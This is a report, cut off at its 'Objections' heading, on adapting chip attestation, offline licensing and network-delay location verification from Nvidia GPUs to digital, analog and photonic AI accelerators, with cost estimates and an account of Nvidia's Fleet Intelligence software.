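# Adapting on-chip attestation, licensing and location verification to AI accelerators other than GPUs

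## The mechanisms and the parts of an accelerator

An AI accelerator is a processor built to run neural-network arithmetic. Graphics processing units (GPUs), most of them Nvidia's, are the most common kind. Google, Amazon and other companies design their own digital accelerators, and a smaller group of firms and laboratories builds chips that compute with electric currents or light. Since October 2022, when the United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China, researchers have proposed building governance mechanisms into AI accelerators. These mechanisms are features of a chip or its firmware that prove or restrict who uses it, where and how. Attestation, operating licences and location verification are three frequent proposals.

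Most of the designs start from security features that Nvidia's GPUs already have. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) warns against fitting the mechanisms too closely to today's most common chips, since Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI all have their own chip projects. Chips that compute with currents or light differ even more from GPUs. Whether a mechanism could work on those chips depends on what it needs and which parts of the machine could supply it.

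### Three mechanisms and their uses

Attestation is a signed statement by a device about itself that can be checked remotely. For example, a regulator might want to know that a chip will no longer accept an old, flawed version of its firmware, the low-level code that runs it. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, outlines how the chip could prove this. The chip puts the lowest version number it still accepts into a report and signs the report with its own private key. The manufacturer keeps the matching public key for every device, so the regulator can confirm which chip produced the report and that nobody has altered it since. Whether the report is true still depends on the code that wrote it.

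An operating licence is a signed permission that expires. Petrie's example allows one particular chip 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which at 1.5 gigahertz is a little under eight days. When the chip starts up, it looks for a licence in its memory and checks the regulator's signature, the device number and the licence number, which must be higher than any it has used before. It then records that number, adds the allowance to a meter and works normally while the meter counts down. At zero it halts until it finds another licence. The chip loses any unused allowance when it is switched off, because saving it would require rewritable memory that the owner cannot tamper with.

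Location verification provides evidence of where a chip is. In its main technical form, a server at a known location sends the chip a random challenge, which the chip signs and returns. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the challenge was sent, the round trip is at most 3,000 kilometres and the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in mainland China. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip look farther away, but cannot make the reply travel faster than light.

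Export control is the most immediate use. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, recounts how a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia and ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller. The smuggler installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China. A working location check would have shown that the chips were no longer responding from Malaysia. If the chips had needed a new licence every eight days, they would have stopped working soon after the regulator stopped issuing licences.

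Domestically, the EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but regulators depend on the developers' own counts, as Ansari notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Signed meter readings would give regulators something to compare those counts with. Rival states need the same kind of check, and they trust each other less than regulators and developers do. CNAS argued in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) that on-chip verification could widen the range of agreements states can make, because each side could check the other's claims about its training runs.

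### What the core computes

Most of the work in a neural network is matrix-vector multiplication. The network's learned numbers, its weights, form a table W, the input is a list x, and each output is a weighted sum:

yᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ

With weights (1, 2) and (3, 4) and the input (5, 6), the outputs are 1·5 + 2·6 = 17 and 3·5 + 4·6 = 39. A layer with n inputs and n outputs needs n² multiplications.

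A digital chip multiplies inputs by weights and adds the products using bits. An electronic analog chip stores each weight as the conductance of a memory cell and applies the inputs as voltages. By Ohm's law, the current through a cell is the product of the two, and the currents from all the cells on one wire add up. In a photonic core, modulators scale the intensity of a beam of light by the input and then by the weight, and a photodiode measures the total. Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026) write in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* that a digital computer executes a sequence of stored instructions, while the program of an analog computer is the way its elements connect. An analog core therefore has no code of its own for a security circuit to check.

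Data move through the system in much the same order whatever the type of core. The host processor, usually an ordinary CPU, prepares the work. The controller, digital logic on or near the accelerator, loads the weights and sequences the operations, and memory holds weights and intermediate results. An analog core also needs digital-to-analog converters (DACs) for its inputs and analog-to-digital converters (ADCs) for its outputs. The network then carries results to other chips. Photonic designs vary a good deal, so the last column of the table follows the rack-mounted prototype that Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues describe in *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (2026).

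| Part | GPU | Digital ASIC, such as Google's TPU | Electronic analog in-memory chip | Photonic processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host processor | Server CPU | Server CPU | CPU of a server or a smaller device | External computer, plus a CPU on the control board |
| Controller | Schedulers and management processors on the chip | Sequencer on the chip | Digital processor, on the chip or beside it | Programmable logic on a separate board |
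| Memory for weights | Memory stacks beside the chip, caches on it | Memory stacks beside the chip, buffers on it | The computing array itself | Voltages that hold the modulators at their settings |
| Data converters | None in the arithmetic path | None in the arithmetic path | DACs before the array, ADCs after it | DACs before the core, ADCs after it |
| Core | Many programmable arithmetic units | Fixed grid of multiply-and-add units | Grid of memory cells whose currents add | Modulators and photodiodes; light intensities add |
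| Network | Fast links between chips, network cards | Dedicated links between chips | Digital routing between arrays on the chip | Ethernet to the external computer |

### Why analog cores need digital electronics

The converters alone are a large part of an analog machine. *Efficient In-Memory Acceleration of Sparse Block Diagonal LLMs* (2025) reports that analog-to-digital converters (ADCs) account for up to 60% of the energy and nearly 80% of the area of analog in-memory accelerators. *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors* (2026) gives lower figures, from an analysis of a single design, of about half the energy and a third of the area for all the peripheral circuits together. The share depends on the read-out circuit and on precision. Where noise is the limiting factor, each extra bit of ADC resolution roughly quadruples the converter's power.

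Larger cores need fewer converters per multiplication, because the number of multiplications grows with n² and the number of converters only with n. The prototype of Meyer and colleagues has just nine inputs and three outputs, so it benefits little from this scaling. They project 0.022 trillion operations per second per watt, with converters and amplifiers using most of the power. An Nvidia H200 achieves about 5.65, based on Nvidia's own figures.

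Digital circuits do the work that the core cannot. In the photonic prototype, the optics handled 97.5% and 99% of the workload in two small image classifiers, and digital circuits did the rest, including the non-linear functions between layers. The last layer of the larger classifier takes 8,192 inputs, so a core with nine inputs has to process it in at least 911 slices, and digital circuits then add the partial sums. According to *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026), these digital operations can become the bottleneck in energy and area on analog accelerators generally.

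Analog values also stray from their targets. Even after a calibration routine had worked out which voltage produces which weight, a single pass through the photonic core gave an error of about 19%. Averaging four passes reduced it to 11%, and further averaging approached a floor near 3%, which Meyer and colleagues attributed mostly to imperfect weight setting. Programming the cells of memory-based chips is similarly imprecise. This is one reason analog chips suit inference (running a finished model) better than training. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) notes that inference keeps the weights fixed, so one calibration serves many runs, whereas training constantly rewrites the weights and wears out the cells. Most governance proposals focus on training, so for now they target the work for which analog hardware is least suited.

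A governance mechanism could run in this digital logic, but whether it would constrain the core depends on packaging. *Neuromorphic artificial intelligence systems* describes an analog chip from the company Mythic in which each of the 76 tiles contains its own small digital processor, on the same silicon as the analog array. The photonic chip of Meyer and colleagues sits on a separate carrier and connects by cable to a general-purpose board that holds the CPU, the programmable logic and the fast converters. An owner could in principle bypass a mechanism on that board by connecting the chip to a different one.

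### Five requirements

Between them, the three mechanisms need five things from a device, whatever its core is made of.

1. A secret key that the owner cannot read. The key ties a signature to one device. If an owner can copy it to a second chip, as O’Gara and colleagues point out, the second chip can answer location checks on behalf of the first.
2. Code that nobody can silently replace. The device has to check the manufacturer's signature on its firmware before running it, and it has to refuse old signed versions as well. Otherwise one flawed release, once signed, remains a way in.
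3. A counter or clock. A licence needs a meter of use and also a record that only moves forward, so that nobody can spend the same licence twice. Petrie suggests spare one-time fuses on the chip for the record. There may be only tens or hundreds of them, in which case each licence has to last longer.
4. A way to stop useful work. The halt has to act on something the computation cannot do without, and the owner must not be able to route around it.
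5. A channel to a verifier. For licences the channel can be very slow: the owner of a chip with no internet connection could send in its device number by email. A location check needs a live connection, because the delay is the measurement.

No single mechanism needs every part on the list. Location verification leaves the timing to the server, so the chip needs no trusted clock. Attestation doesn't block anything, so it needs no part that can stop the chip. A basic licence check needs only the regulator's public key and a device number that nobody can change. It needs a secret key only if the regulator wants proof that owners are using up their licences rather than hoarding them. An accelerator with poor key storage might therefore support a basic licence check but not location verification, which depends on the secret key. An analog core on its own has very few of the parts. It has no firmware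 and no stored count, so the electronics around it would have to supply what is missing.

### Readiness and adversaries

Ansari sorts 20 mechanisms into monitoring (seven), verification (six) and enforcement (seven), and grades each on a four-level scale. "Currently deployable" means that working systems or prototypes exist, "near-term" that only engineering remains, "requires R&D" that the idea is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" that the mechanism is still a concept. The currently deployable mechanisms mostly operate outside the chip: cloud billing records, power monitoring, physical inspection and export controls. Delay-based location checks in software are near-term, and versions with strong tamper resistance require R&D. Attestation is near-term where it builds on commercial trusted execution environments, the parts of a processor that shield code and data from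 the machine's operator. Attestation and hardware-enforced licences both drop to "requires R&D" against a determined state.

These are one author's readings of published work, made without a panel of experts, and Ansari says the taxonomy does not systematically cover neuromorphic or optical hardware. They also seem more pessimistic than Petrie's 2024 view that a firmware licence could reach existing chips within a year. Most of the difference comes from the attacker each author assumes. Petrie accepts that his minimal version is open to physical attack but bets that such attacks would be hard to repeat across thousands of chips.

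Ansari divides attackers into three tiers. Commercial actors want to avoid fees or reporting, and mostly attack software and licence logic. Signed firmware and a sound root of trust (the small circuit that holds the key and checks the first code to run) can in principle counter them. Well-resourced non-state groups can also physically attack selected chips. States have specialised laboratories that can take a chip apart, but even they cannot plausibly do this to thousands of chips. The greater danger from states is that they could plant a flaw during design or manufacture that affects a whole production run.

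Ansari therefore argues that governance hardware should aim to be tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof, because nobody knows how to build a chip that defeats every attack, including those by states. Tamper-evident hardware has to make cheating cost more than compliance for the first two tiers, and against states it has to leave traces that an inspector can find later. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for signs of diversion but cannot prevent it by force.

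The argument is sound where inspectors can examine the chips. CNAS attached the same condition in 2024, saying that tamper evidence could be enough where occasional physical inspections are possible. Tamper evidence suits a treaty between states that admit inspectors and would be embarrassed to be caught. It works badly against smuggling, because inspectors never see the smuggled chips, and it does nothing about an owner who doesn't care about being discovered. A regulator who finds chips missing or opened can still withhold their next licences, but that only works if the tampering has left the licence check intact.

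## Attestation and licensing on GPUs

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs already support attestation by producing signed reports about themselves. Licensing exists only as designs, which reuse some of the same parts. How far either could carry over to another kind of accelerator depends on which steps use GPU-specific features, which rely on the vendor's firmware, and which need only some digital logic essential to the core.

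### How an Nvidia GPU attests

Nvidia added attestation to the H100 as part of confidential computing, a mode that keeps a cloud provider from reading or altering the data of customers who run models on its machines. Nvidia keeps most of the design secret. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs it from patents, open-source driver code and intercepted messages between the driver and an H100.

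1. **Key.** During manufacture, a unique private key goes into fuses on the chip, where only one small security processor can read it. Nvidia signs a certificate for the matching public key, and a chain of further certificates leads back to Nvidia's own root certificate.
2. **Secure boot.** When the GPU starts, permanent code on the chip checks Nvidia's signature on the first piece of firmware before running it. The checking continues, piece by piece, through three small processors on the GPU. Some boards add a separate controller that also checks the first piece.
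3. **Measurement.** The GPU computes a hash of its firmware, a short fingerprint that changes if the code changes. It mixes this with the fused secret to derive a second key, the attestation key.
4. **Report.** On request, the GPU returns 64 records, each with the hash of a piece of firmware or a configuration, plus the version numbers of its driver and firmware. It signs all of this with the attestation key.
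5. **Check.** The verifier follows the certificates back to its own copy of Nvidia's root certificate, in case the driver has supplied a false one. It asks an online Nvidia service whether any certificate is revoked, downloads the expected hashes for those versions, also from Nvidia, and compares. A single mismatch is a failure.

The GPU relies on the host CPU for this. The driver and the verifier run in a confidential virtual machine, a trusted execution environment whose entire memory the CPU encrypts to protect it from the machine's operator. Intel and AMD sell CPUs with this feature. The driver and the GPU agree on session keys to protect data passing between them, and a firewall on the GPU blocks the rest of the machine from accessing the GPU's protected memory.

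The CPU also signs a measurement of the software that the virtual machine loaded at launch. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a remote check that uses both this measurement and the GPU's report on its firmware. The GPU's report does not identify the workload, so a claim that a chip is running the declared training code depends mainly on the CPU. Gu and colleagues point out that anyone who compromises the virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection.

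Even two sound attestation reports would not by themselves prove which code, model and data ran. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) lists getting from trustworthy system software to that proof as an open problem, because a user might disguise the workload. Today's attestation can show a regulator that a genuine H100 is running approved firmware. That is roughly what a licensing scheme needs from attestation, but a treaty on training runs would need much more.

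A verifier also has to trust Nvidia for the root certificate, the list of revoked certificates and the expected hashes. Outsiders can check little of the rest of the system. Nvidia has named one processor in a talk and another in its patents as the one that generates the attestation report. Gu and colleagues could not determine which is right, though they think it makes no difference to security. They also read every address in the GPU's 16-megabyte control region. With confidential computing on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 still returned values, and Nvidia has not published what those registers do. A cloud customer may accept this because of Nvidia's reputation, but a government that regards Nvidia as a rival's company probably would not.

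### From one GPU to eight

The first confidential computing software for the H100 supported only a single GPU, and older accounts describe confidential computing as having this limit. Gu and colleagues used a server with eight H100s but could assign only one to a confidential virtual machine. A later Nvidia update allowed several, but left the traffic between GPUs unencrypted for speed. The next generation, Blackwell, also encrypts this traffic.

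Asad and Grunseid, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, tested eight Blackwell B200s in one server with the protection on and off. The protection slowed serving of a 229-billion-parameter model by about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight. It slowed training on eight GPUs by 10 to 13%. With badly configured software, performance fell by 30 to 40%.

The arithmetic ran at almost full speed. The delay came from commands and data crossing encrypted boundaries. Each command from the host to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer, so a program that sent 185 commands for each step of generating text added about 2.2 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.5. Links between GPUs lost 11 to 18% of their bandwidth, which slows training most because the chips constantly exchange results. Because the slowdown comes from the boundaries, it would probably occur in the same places on an accelerator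 with a different core, at its controller and its links.

These results show that the single-GPU limit is out of date, but only within one server. A large training run uses thousands of chips across many servers, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers. They also assumed the system was secure, excluded attestation time, and tested no GPU generation later than Blackwell.

### When the owner is the attacker

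Confidential computing protects a tenant from the operator of a machine. Its threat model excludes attackers who open the chip package to probe the circuits, and it does not guarantee that the machine will keep running. A regulator must guard against the machine's owner, who is a harder opponent because they hold the hardware for years and can leave confidential computing switched off.

Researchers with physical access to the hardware have defeated commercial enclaves. An owner who did the same to the host CPU could give false evidence about the software on it, even if the GPU's own key stayed secret. A regulator can therefore reasonably rely on remote attestation if the owner attacks only through software. If the owner is willing to open the machine, the regulator also needs inspections or a secure enclosure around the server.

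A missing report is easier to handle. Baker and colleagues suggest presuming a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as nuclear inspectors do. This works for chips the regulator knows about, but the regulator won't notice a missing report from a smuggled chip. Licensing is meant to cover smuggled chips, because a chip that receives no new license from the regulator eventually stops working.

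### Offline licensing

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, proposed such licences in 2024, as did CNAS. RAND called the mechanism offline licensing because the chip can check a licence without a network connection. Petrie turned the idea into a firmware design the same year.

An owner applying for licences might have to state where its chips are and what they are for. Petrie would not let manufacturers decide whether to grant licences, because they have commercial reasons to avoid refusing customers. He also suggests that a licence might need signatures from two-thirds of a group of regulators, so that a single stolen key could not unlock chips. Baker and colleagues want several parties to approve enforcement to prevent abuse by whoever controls the mechanism.

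The chip checks each licence with the regulator's public key, which is stored in firmware that the vendor signs. Anyone who can sign firmware can therefore replace the regulator's key or remove the check, so the licence is only as secure as the vendor's signing key. If the chip lacks secure memory for recording used licences, it can generate a random number at startup for the regulator to sign, so an old licence will not match the new number.

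Petrie chose clock cycles for the countdown partly because every AI chip can count them. The H100 also has more detailed counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses, network traffic and power. Ansari reports RAND's suggestion that a licence could set a maximum for these. However, Nvidia built the counters for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest of the proposed meters against a hostile owner. Using them also conflicts somewhat with confidential computing, which disables detailed profiling on Blackwell so that the profiler cannot leak protected data. A chip that was both metered and confidential would probably need firmware that released only signed totals.

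Petrie does not specify how the firmware would enforce the halt on a particular GPU, or how to stop an owner from disabling it. He nevertheless expects a proof of concept to take about three months and a sturdier version six. He compares the task with the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, which had to recognise a type of workload, whereas licensing does not depend on what the chip is doing. The comparison is fair for the check and the meter, but less reassuring about the halt, because an owner would have much more to gain from disabling it than miners had from evading Nvidia's limits.

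### Petrie's security blocks

An attacker only has to defeat one check to bypass a firmware licence. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, instead proposes thousands of small circuits, each of which checks its own licences and controls its own part of the chip.

Every block powers on with an allowance of zero. It generates a random 128-bit number, which the chip sends to the regulator, usually through the owner. The regulator signs the number and sends it back. The block checks the signature against a public key hardwired into the circuit, then raises its allowance. Each operation the block permits reduces the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops.

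When a block stops working, the chip loses a simple function that it needs everywhere, which might be addition or routing packets of data left or right according to the first bit of their address. If enough of these functions fail, the chip's results are useless. To get around this, an owner would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them.

The random numbers prevent reuse of old licences. If a million chips with 10,000 blocks each received two licences a day for five years, the regulator would sign about 3.65 × 10¹³ numbers. There are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible numbers, so the chance that a new one matches any earlier one is about 10⁻²⁵.

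The claim that the blocks are small also holds up. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, at roughly four transistors each:

9,000 × 4 = 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 per block

10,000 blocks × 40,000 = 4 × 10⁸ transistors

4 × 10⁸ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁰ transistors in an H100) = 0.005, or 0.5%

This is a share of the chip's transistors. The blocks would take up the same share of its area only if they were packed as tightly as everything else, but even at half the density they would take up about 1%. Petrie expects the chip to send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers, which fits a chip with somewhat under 1,000 blocks, but 10,000 blocks with 16 bytes each would produce 160 kilobytes. A network could easily carry either amount, though operators of data centres with no outside connection may object to regularly exporting any random-looking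 data.

Since the main design stores only a public key, the chip holds no secret for an attacker to extract. Petrie would mix in other designs so that one flaw could not unlock every block. One of them uses no cryptography; the block and the regulator instead share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence must supply 50 that the block picks at random. After about 100 licences the owner has seen at most half of the secret, so about 25 of the next 50 bits are still unknown. Trying all 2²⁵ combinations at one per second would take about a year. This version puts a secret on the chip, so each block needs a different secret.

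The scheme has drawbacks besides the transistors it adds. If some route through the chip avoids the blocks, an owner can write programs that use only that route, so auditors have to examine the whole layout. A fault in the blocks could stop legitimate work, and losing every copy of the regulator's private key would eventually disable all the chips. Ansari objects that the blocks are spread across the chip and exposed, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them. A separate guarantee processor in an enclosure would be easier to protect, but it would be a single point of failure. The blocks also cannot be added to chips already sold, and designing and manufacturing new chips takes years.

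Part of the protection comes from the manufacturing process. Petrie argues that common circuit-editing tools cannot resolve the features of chips made on processes below 7 nanometres. An accelerator with the same circuit blocks, made on an older process with larger features, would have less of this protection.

### What each step depends on

"Digital logic" in the table means logic that the core cannot work without. A step that depends on vendor firmware also needs a processor to run that firmware.

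| Step | On an Nvidia GPU | Depends on | Needed on another accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret key | Fuses that one security processor can read | Digital logic | Fuses and a small processor, tied physically to the core |
| Secure boot | Permanent code, then firmware signed by Nvidia | Vendor firmware | Signed firmware for the controller |
| Signed report | Firmware hashes and an attestation key | Vendor firmware | Code that measures the controller's firmware and settings |
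| Verifier's check | Nvidia's certificates and expected hashes | Vendor's records, outside the chip | The same records from its own vendor |
| Protected link to the CPU | Memory firewall and encryption circuits | GPU | Equivalent circuits in the controller, and a suitable CPU |
| Protected links between chips | Encryption built into Blackwell's links | GPU | Encryption on its own links |
| Licence issue | Regulator signs for a device number | None of the three | A device number that the owner cannot change |
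| Licence check | Proposed firmware | Vendor firmware | Signed firmware and a record of used licences |
| Countdown | Clock cycles, or the H100's counters | Digital logic for cycles; GPU for the counters | A clock, or new counters |
| Halt | Proposed firmware; method unspecified | Vendor firmware | Firmware control over something essential |
| Security blocks | Proposed circuits | Digital logic | Essential digital functions spread through the chip |

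Even the steps marked "GPU" are specific to Nvidia's circuits. Gu and colleagues cite confidential computing designs for two other kinds of AI processor, IPUs and NPUs, where researchers have generally been freer to change the hardware.

Security blocks can work on chips other than GPUs, but they need digital logic to control, which a GPU has throughout. An analog array of 1,000 by 1,000 cells performs a million multiplications with no digital logic inside it, so blocks could control only its 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, or the circuits that serve them. Covering those would take fewer blocks than covering a GPU, but an owner would also have fewer blocks to defeat.

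## Location verification for chips of any kind

Location verification requires less of an accelerator than licensing does. It needs a secret key, a circuit that signs quickly and a live network connection, and many kinds of hardware other than GPUs have all three. But a signed reply locates only the part that holds the key, which in an analog machine may not be the computing core.

### From a signed reply to a distance

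*Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024), written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes locating chips by measuring network delay, using the signed challenge and reply already described. It rejects satellite positioning because researchers have faked GPS signals with about $200 of equipment, and because the signals often don't reach chips inside a data centre. Under the proposed scheme, the manufacturer gives each chip a secret key and passes the matching public key to the operator of landmark servers, which are ordinary computers at known locations. A landmark server then sends the chip a new random number for each check, so that the owner cannot prepare a reply in advance. The server times how long the signed reply takes to arrive and uses the public key to confirm which chip signed it.

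The landmark converts the delay into a maximum distance with a short formula, where v is the speed of the signal, t the round-trip time and p the time the chip spent processing the challenge:

distance ≤ v × (t − p) / 2

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, compared with 300 in a vacuum. If p is negligible, the 10-millisecond reply therefore places the chip within 200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000 kilometres at fibre speed, compared with 1,500 kilometres at vacuum speed.

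The assumed signal speed can decide whether an honest owner passes the check. Brass and Aarne give an example with a landmark in Osaka and measured internet delays. A chip in Tokyo has a one-way delay of 4.665 milliseconds, which at fibre speed puts it within 933 kilometres of Osaka and so outside China. If the owner resells the chip to a firm in Shanghai, the delay rises to 24.24 milliseconds and the maximum distance to 4,848 kilometres, so the regulator can no longer rule out China. At vacuum speed, even the Tokyo chip could be 1,400 kilometres from Osaka, just far enough to be in Shanghai. It would fail the check until someone installed a closer landmark.

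Vacuum speed is still the safer assumption against a capable opponent, because radio and laser links can be faster than fibre but nothing can outpace light in a vacuum. But it causes more false alarms. Based on some experiments with real delays, Brass and Aarne expect that it would often fail to confirm that a chip near a landmark is there, perhaps in more than half of cases. Internet routes are also indirect. Brass and Aarne found an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away.

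These problems matter less if the regulator only wants to know that a chip is outside certain countries. A slow reply then doesn't count as proof, so an owner gains nothing by adding delay. Finding out where an unknown chip is would be much harder. Brass and Aarne cite tests in which added delays shifted an estimated position by up to 1,000 kilometres and had a 74% chance of escaping detection.

### Slow signatures

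Processing time loosens the bound on a chip's distance unless the landmark can subtract it. Suppose a chip is 500 kilometres from a landmark, connected by a direct fibre, and takes 5 milliseconds to sign. The signal spends another 5 milliseconds travelling, so the reply arrives after 10. Subtracting the signing time gives the correct distance at fibre speed, 200 × 5 / 2 = 500 kilometres. Without the subtraction, the bound is 1,000 kilometres at fibre speed, or 1,500 at vacuum speed. Each millisecond that isn't subtracted adds 150 kilometres at vacuum speed, so a circuit that took 100 milliseconds to sign would add 15,000 kilometres and make the check almost useless.

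Subtracting the usual signing time from the measured delay is risky. If a landmark subtracts 100 milliseconds but the owner can make the circuit sign in 80, the chip will appear 3,000 kilometres closer than it is. A landmark can safely subtract only the shortest time in which the circuit could sign. Near a border, the margin for error is very small. Gdańsk is about 100 kilometres from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, so a landmark there that assumes signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum could establish that a chip is outside the exclave only if the signed reply arrived within 0.67 milliseconds.

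If a chip's signing circuit is slow, its designer could move the signature out of the timed exchange. The chip would commit to a secret random number beforehand, combine it with the challenge in one simple, fast operation, reply immediately and sign a record of the exchange afterwards. The secret number has to stay inside the protected circuit until the timed exchange ends, or a helper close to the landmark could answer in the chip's place. This would suit a controller made on an older process, since only that one operation has to be fast.

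### Why no GPU is needed

The protocol involves no neural-network arithmetic. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016) applied the idea to ordinary web servers. It points out that recording a server's location in its certificate doesn't guarantee where the server is when someone later connects to it. Brass and Aarne also cite a 2021 design that used secure enclaves in Intel processors for both the machine and the landmark. A supplier quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* suggests building the measurement into startup, so that a separate security processor could establish that it was in North America before the rest of the system ran.

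The device needs a trustworthy clock only if it must lock itself when it has gone too long without passing a check.

### Landmarks and their cost

Brass and Aarne estimated that several dozen landmark servers at most would cover the world, with more of them near restricted countries, and that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. They estimated that each server would cost roughly $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. At the top of those ranges, 40 servers would cost $900,000 over three years, which is consistent with their estimate for the whole system.

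Even $1 million is small compared with the value of the smuggling the system is meant to catch. US prosecutors have charged smuggling rings with trying to send more than $160 million worth of Nvidia processors to China, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*.

Physical inspection is the main alternative to delay checks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared the two in September 2026 and found delay checks more cost-effective. It concluded that the best system would probably use delay checks for most chips and add a small number of inspections.

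Makers of other accelerators could share the same landmark servers, which only need each chip's public key. Each maker would have to pay to put keys into its chips and protect those keys, which is a larger burden for a small photonics company than for Nvidia, whose data-centre GPUs already have keys.

### Which part has been located

An Nvidia GPU has its key on the same piece of silicon as its arithmetic units, so the key moves with the GPU. An analog chip built like Mythic's, with digital processors beside the analog arrays on one piece of silicon, could have the same protection if its maker added a key and a signing circuit.

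A location check could not cover the photonic core in the prototype by Meyer and colleagues, because a cable connects the core to the control board. If the board held the key, an owner could leave the board in Japan, where it would answer every challenge correctly, and send the photonic chip to China to run on a different board. The landmark's result would be correct for the board but would not show where the chip was. Because of this binding problem, a location check covers an analog core only if something ties the core to the key.

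| Where the key is | What a fast reply locates | How the core could end up elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| In the core's package | The package | Someone opens the package and separates the two, or extracts the key |
| In a separate controller | The controller | Someone connects the core to another controller |
| Elsewhere on the board | The board | Someone removes the core and mounts it on another board |
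| In the host CPU or network card | The server | Someone moves the whole accelerator card to another server |

The easiest places to install a key give the weakest evidence of an accelerator's location. Many server CPUs already have keys, so a regulator could locate hosts without any change to the accelerators. But an owner can move an accelerator card in minutes without special skill. One host may also serve eight accelerators, and its reply would be the same if seven of them had been removed. A key in the core's package gives much better evidence, but the chipmaker has to plan for it before manufacture. A secure enclosure around the core and controller would be a compromise for hardware in which they are separate parts.

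Before it signs, the controller could also check that the core is present by sending it a random test pattern and comparing the output with a stored record. Someone with physical access can extract keys, so *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes recognising a GPU by its hardware fingerprint instead. The method re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. Analog cores may be even easier to tell apart, because small manufacturing differences directly affect their results.

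The controller could also time the core's answer, with the formula the landmark uses. An answer within a microsecond would put the core no more than 150 metres away, so the owner could not relay the test to a core in another country. Imitation is harder to prevent. The photonic prototype has only 27 weight settings, and an owner who had measured them could probably program a small digital circuit to give the same answers. A larger core would be harder to copy, but its behaviour also drifts with temperature and age. The controller would therefore have to tolerate some mismatch, and the more it tolerates, the easier imitation becomes.

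### Nvidia's software

Nvidia first described its software publicly in December 2025, as an optional service for monitoring the power use, temperature and errors of a customer's GPUs. It did not present the software as a way to catch smugglers. Customers would install it themselves, and it could read data but not change any settings. Nvidia added that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. According to TRT World, an Nvidia official said that month that the software would also estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. It would use the GPU's confidential computing functions and start with the Blackwell generation. The two accounts are compatible because the location check uses a key that the GPU already has for other purposes.

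The service became Fleet Intelligence, and joining it is now less voluntary. In early November 2026, Nvidia told cloud companies in Southeast Asia that they had to enrol their chips to become official partners, which would give them preferential access to new chips. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the tool did not share locations with Nvidia or the US government by default.

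On 30 November, Nvidia went further and said it would require all "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use the software. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* reports that the software will verify the identity and location of products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites. According to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026), Nvidia has not disclosed when the requirement starts, which generations of chips it covers, or what happens to a company that refuses.

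How much the check proves depends on which machine measures the network delay. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag*, a Vietnamese account based on The Register, describes software that collects the delay along with power and temperature readings, has the GPU sign them all with its key, and sends them to Nvidia. If the software on the customer's machine measures the delay, a dishonest customer might change the figure before the GPU signs it. If Nvidia's server measures it, as in Brass and Aarne's protocol, the customer can only make the chip look farther away.

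Coverage is also small so far. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. An Nvidia spokesperson had claimed in October 2026 that tens of millions of its GPUs were in service in approved countries, so the share covered is probably less than 1%. Nvidia can raise that share because cloud companies badly want its chips. A start-up selling analog accelerators would have less power to require such software, and might lose customers if it tried.

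Reuters reported in May 2025, citing two people familiar with Google's operations, that Google tracks the location of its in-house AI chips in its data centres for security. Reuters did not describe the method. A good inventory system might be enough, because Google owns both the chips and the buildings and does not have to guard against an uncooperative owner. The report suggests that tracking a large fleet of TPUs is practical, but it is not evidence that a TPU could prove its location while held by a customer who wanted to hide it.

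### Objections

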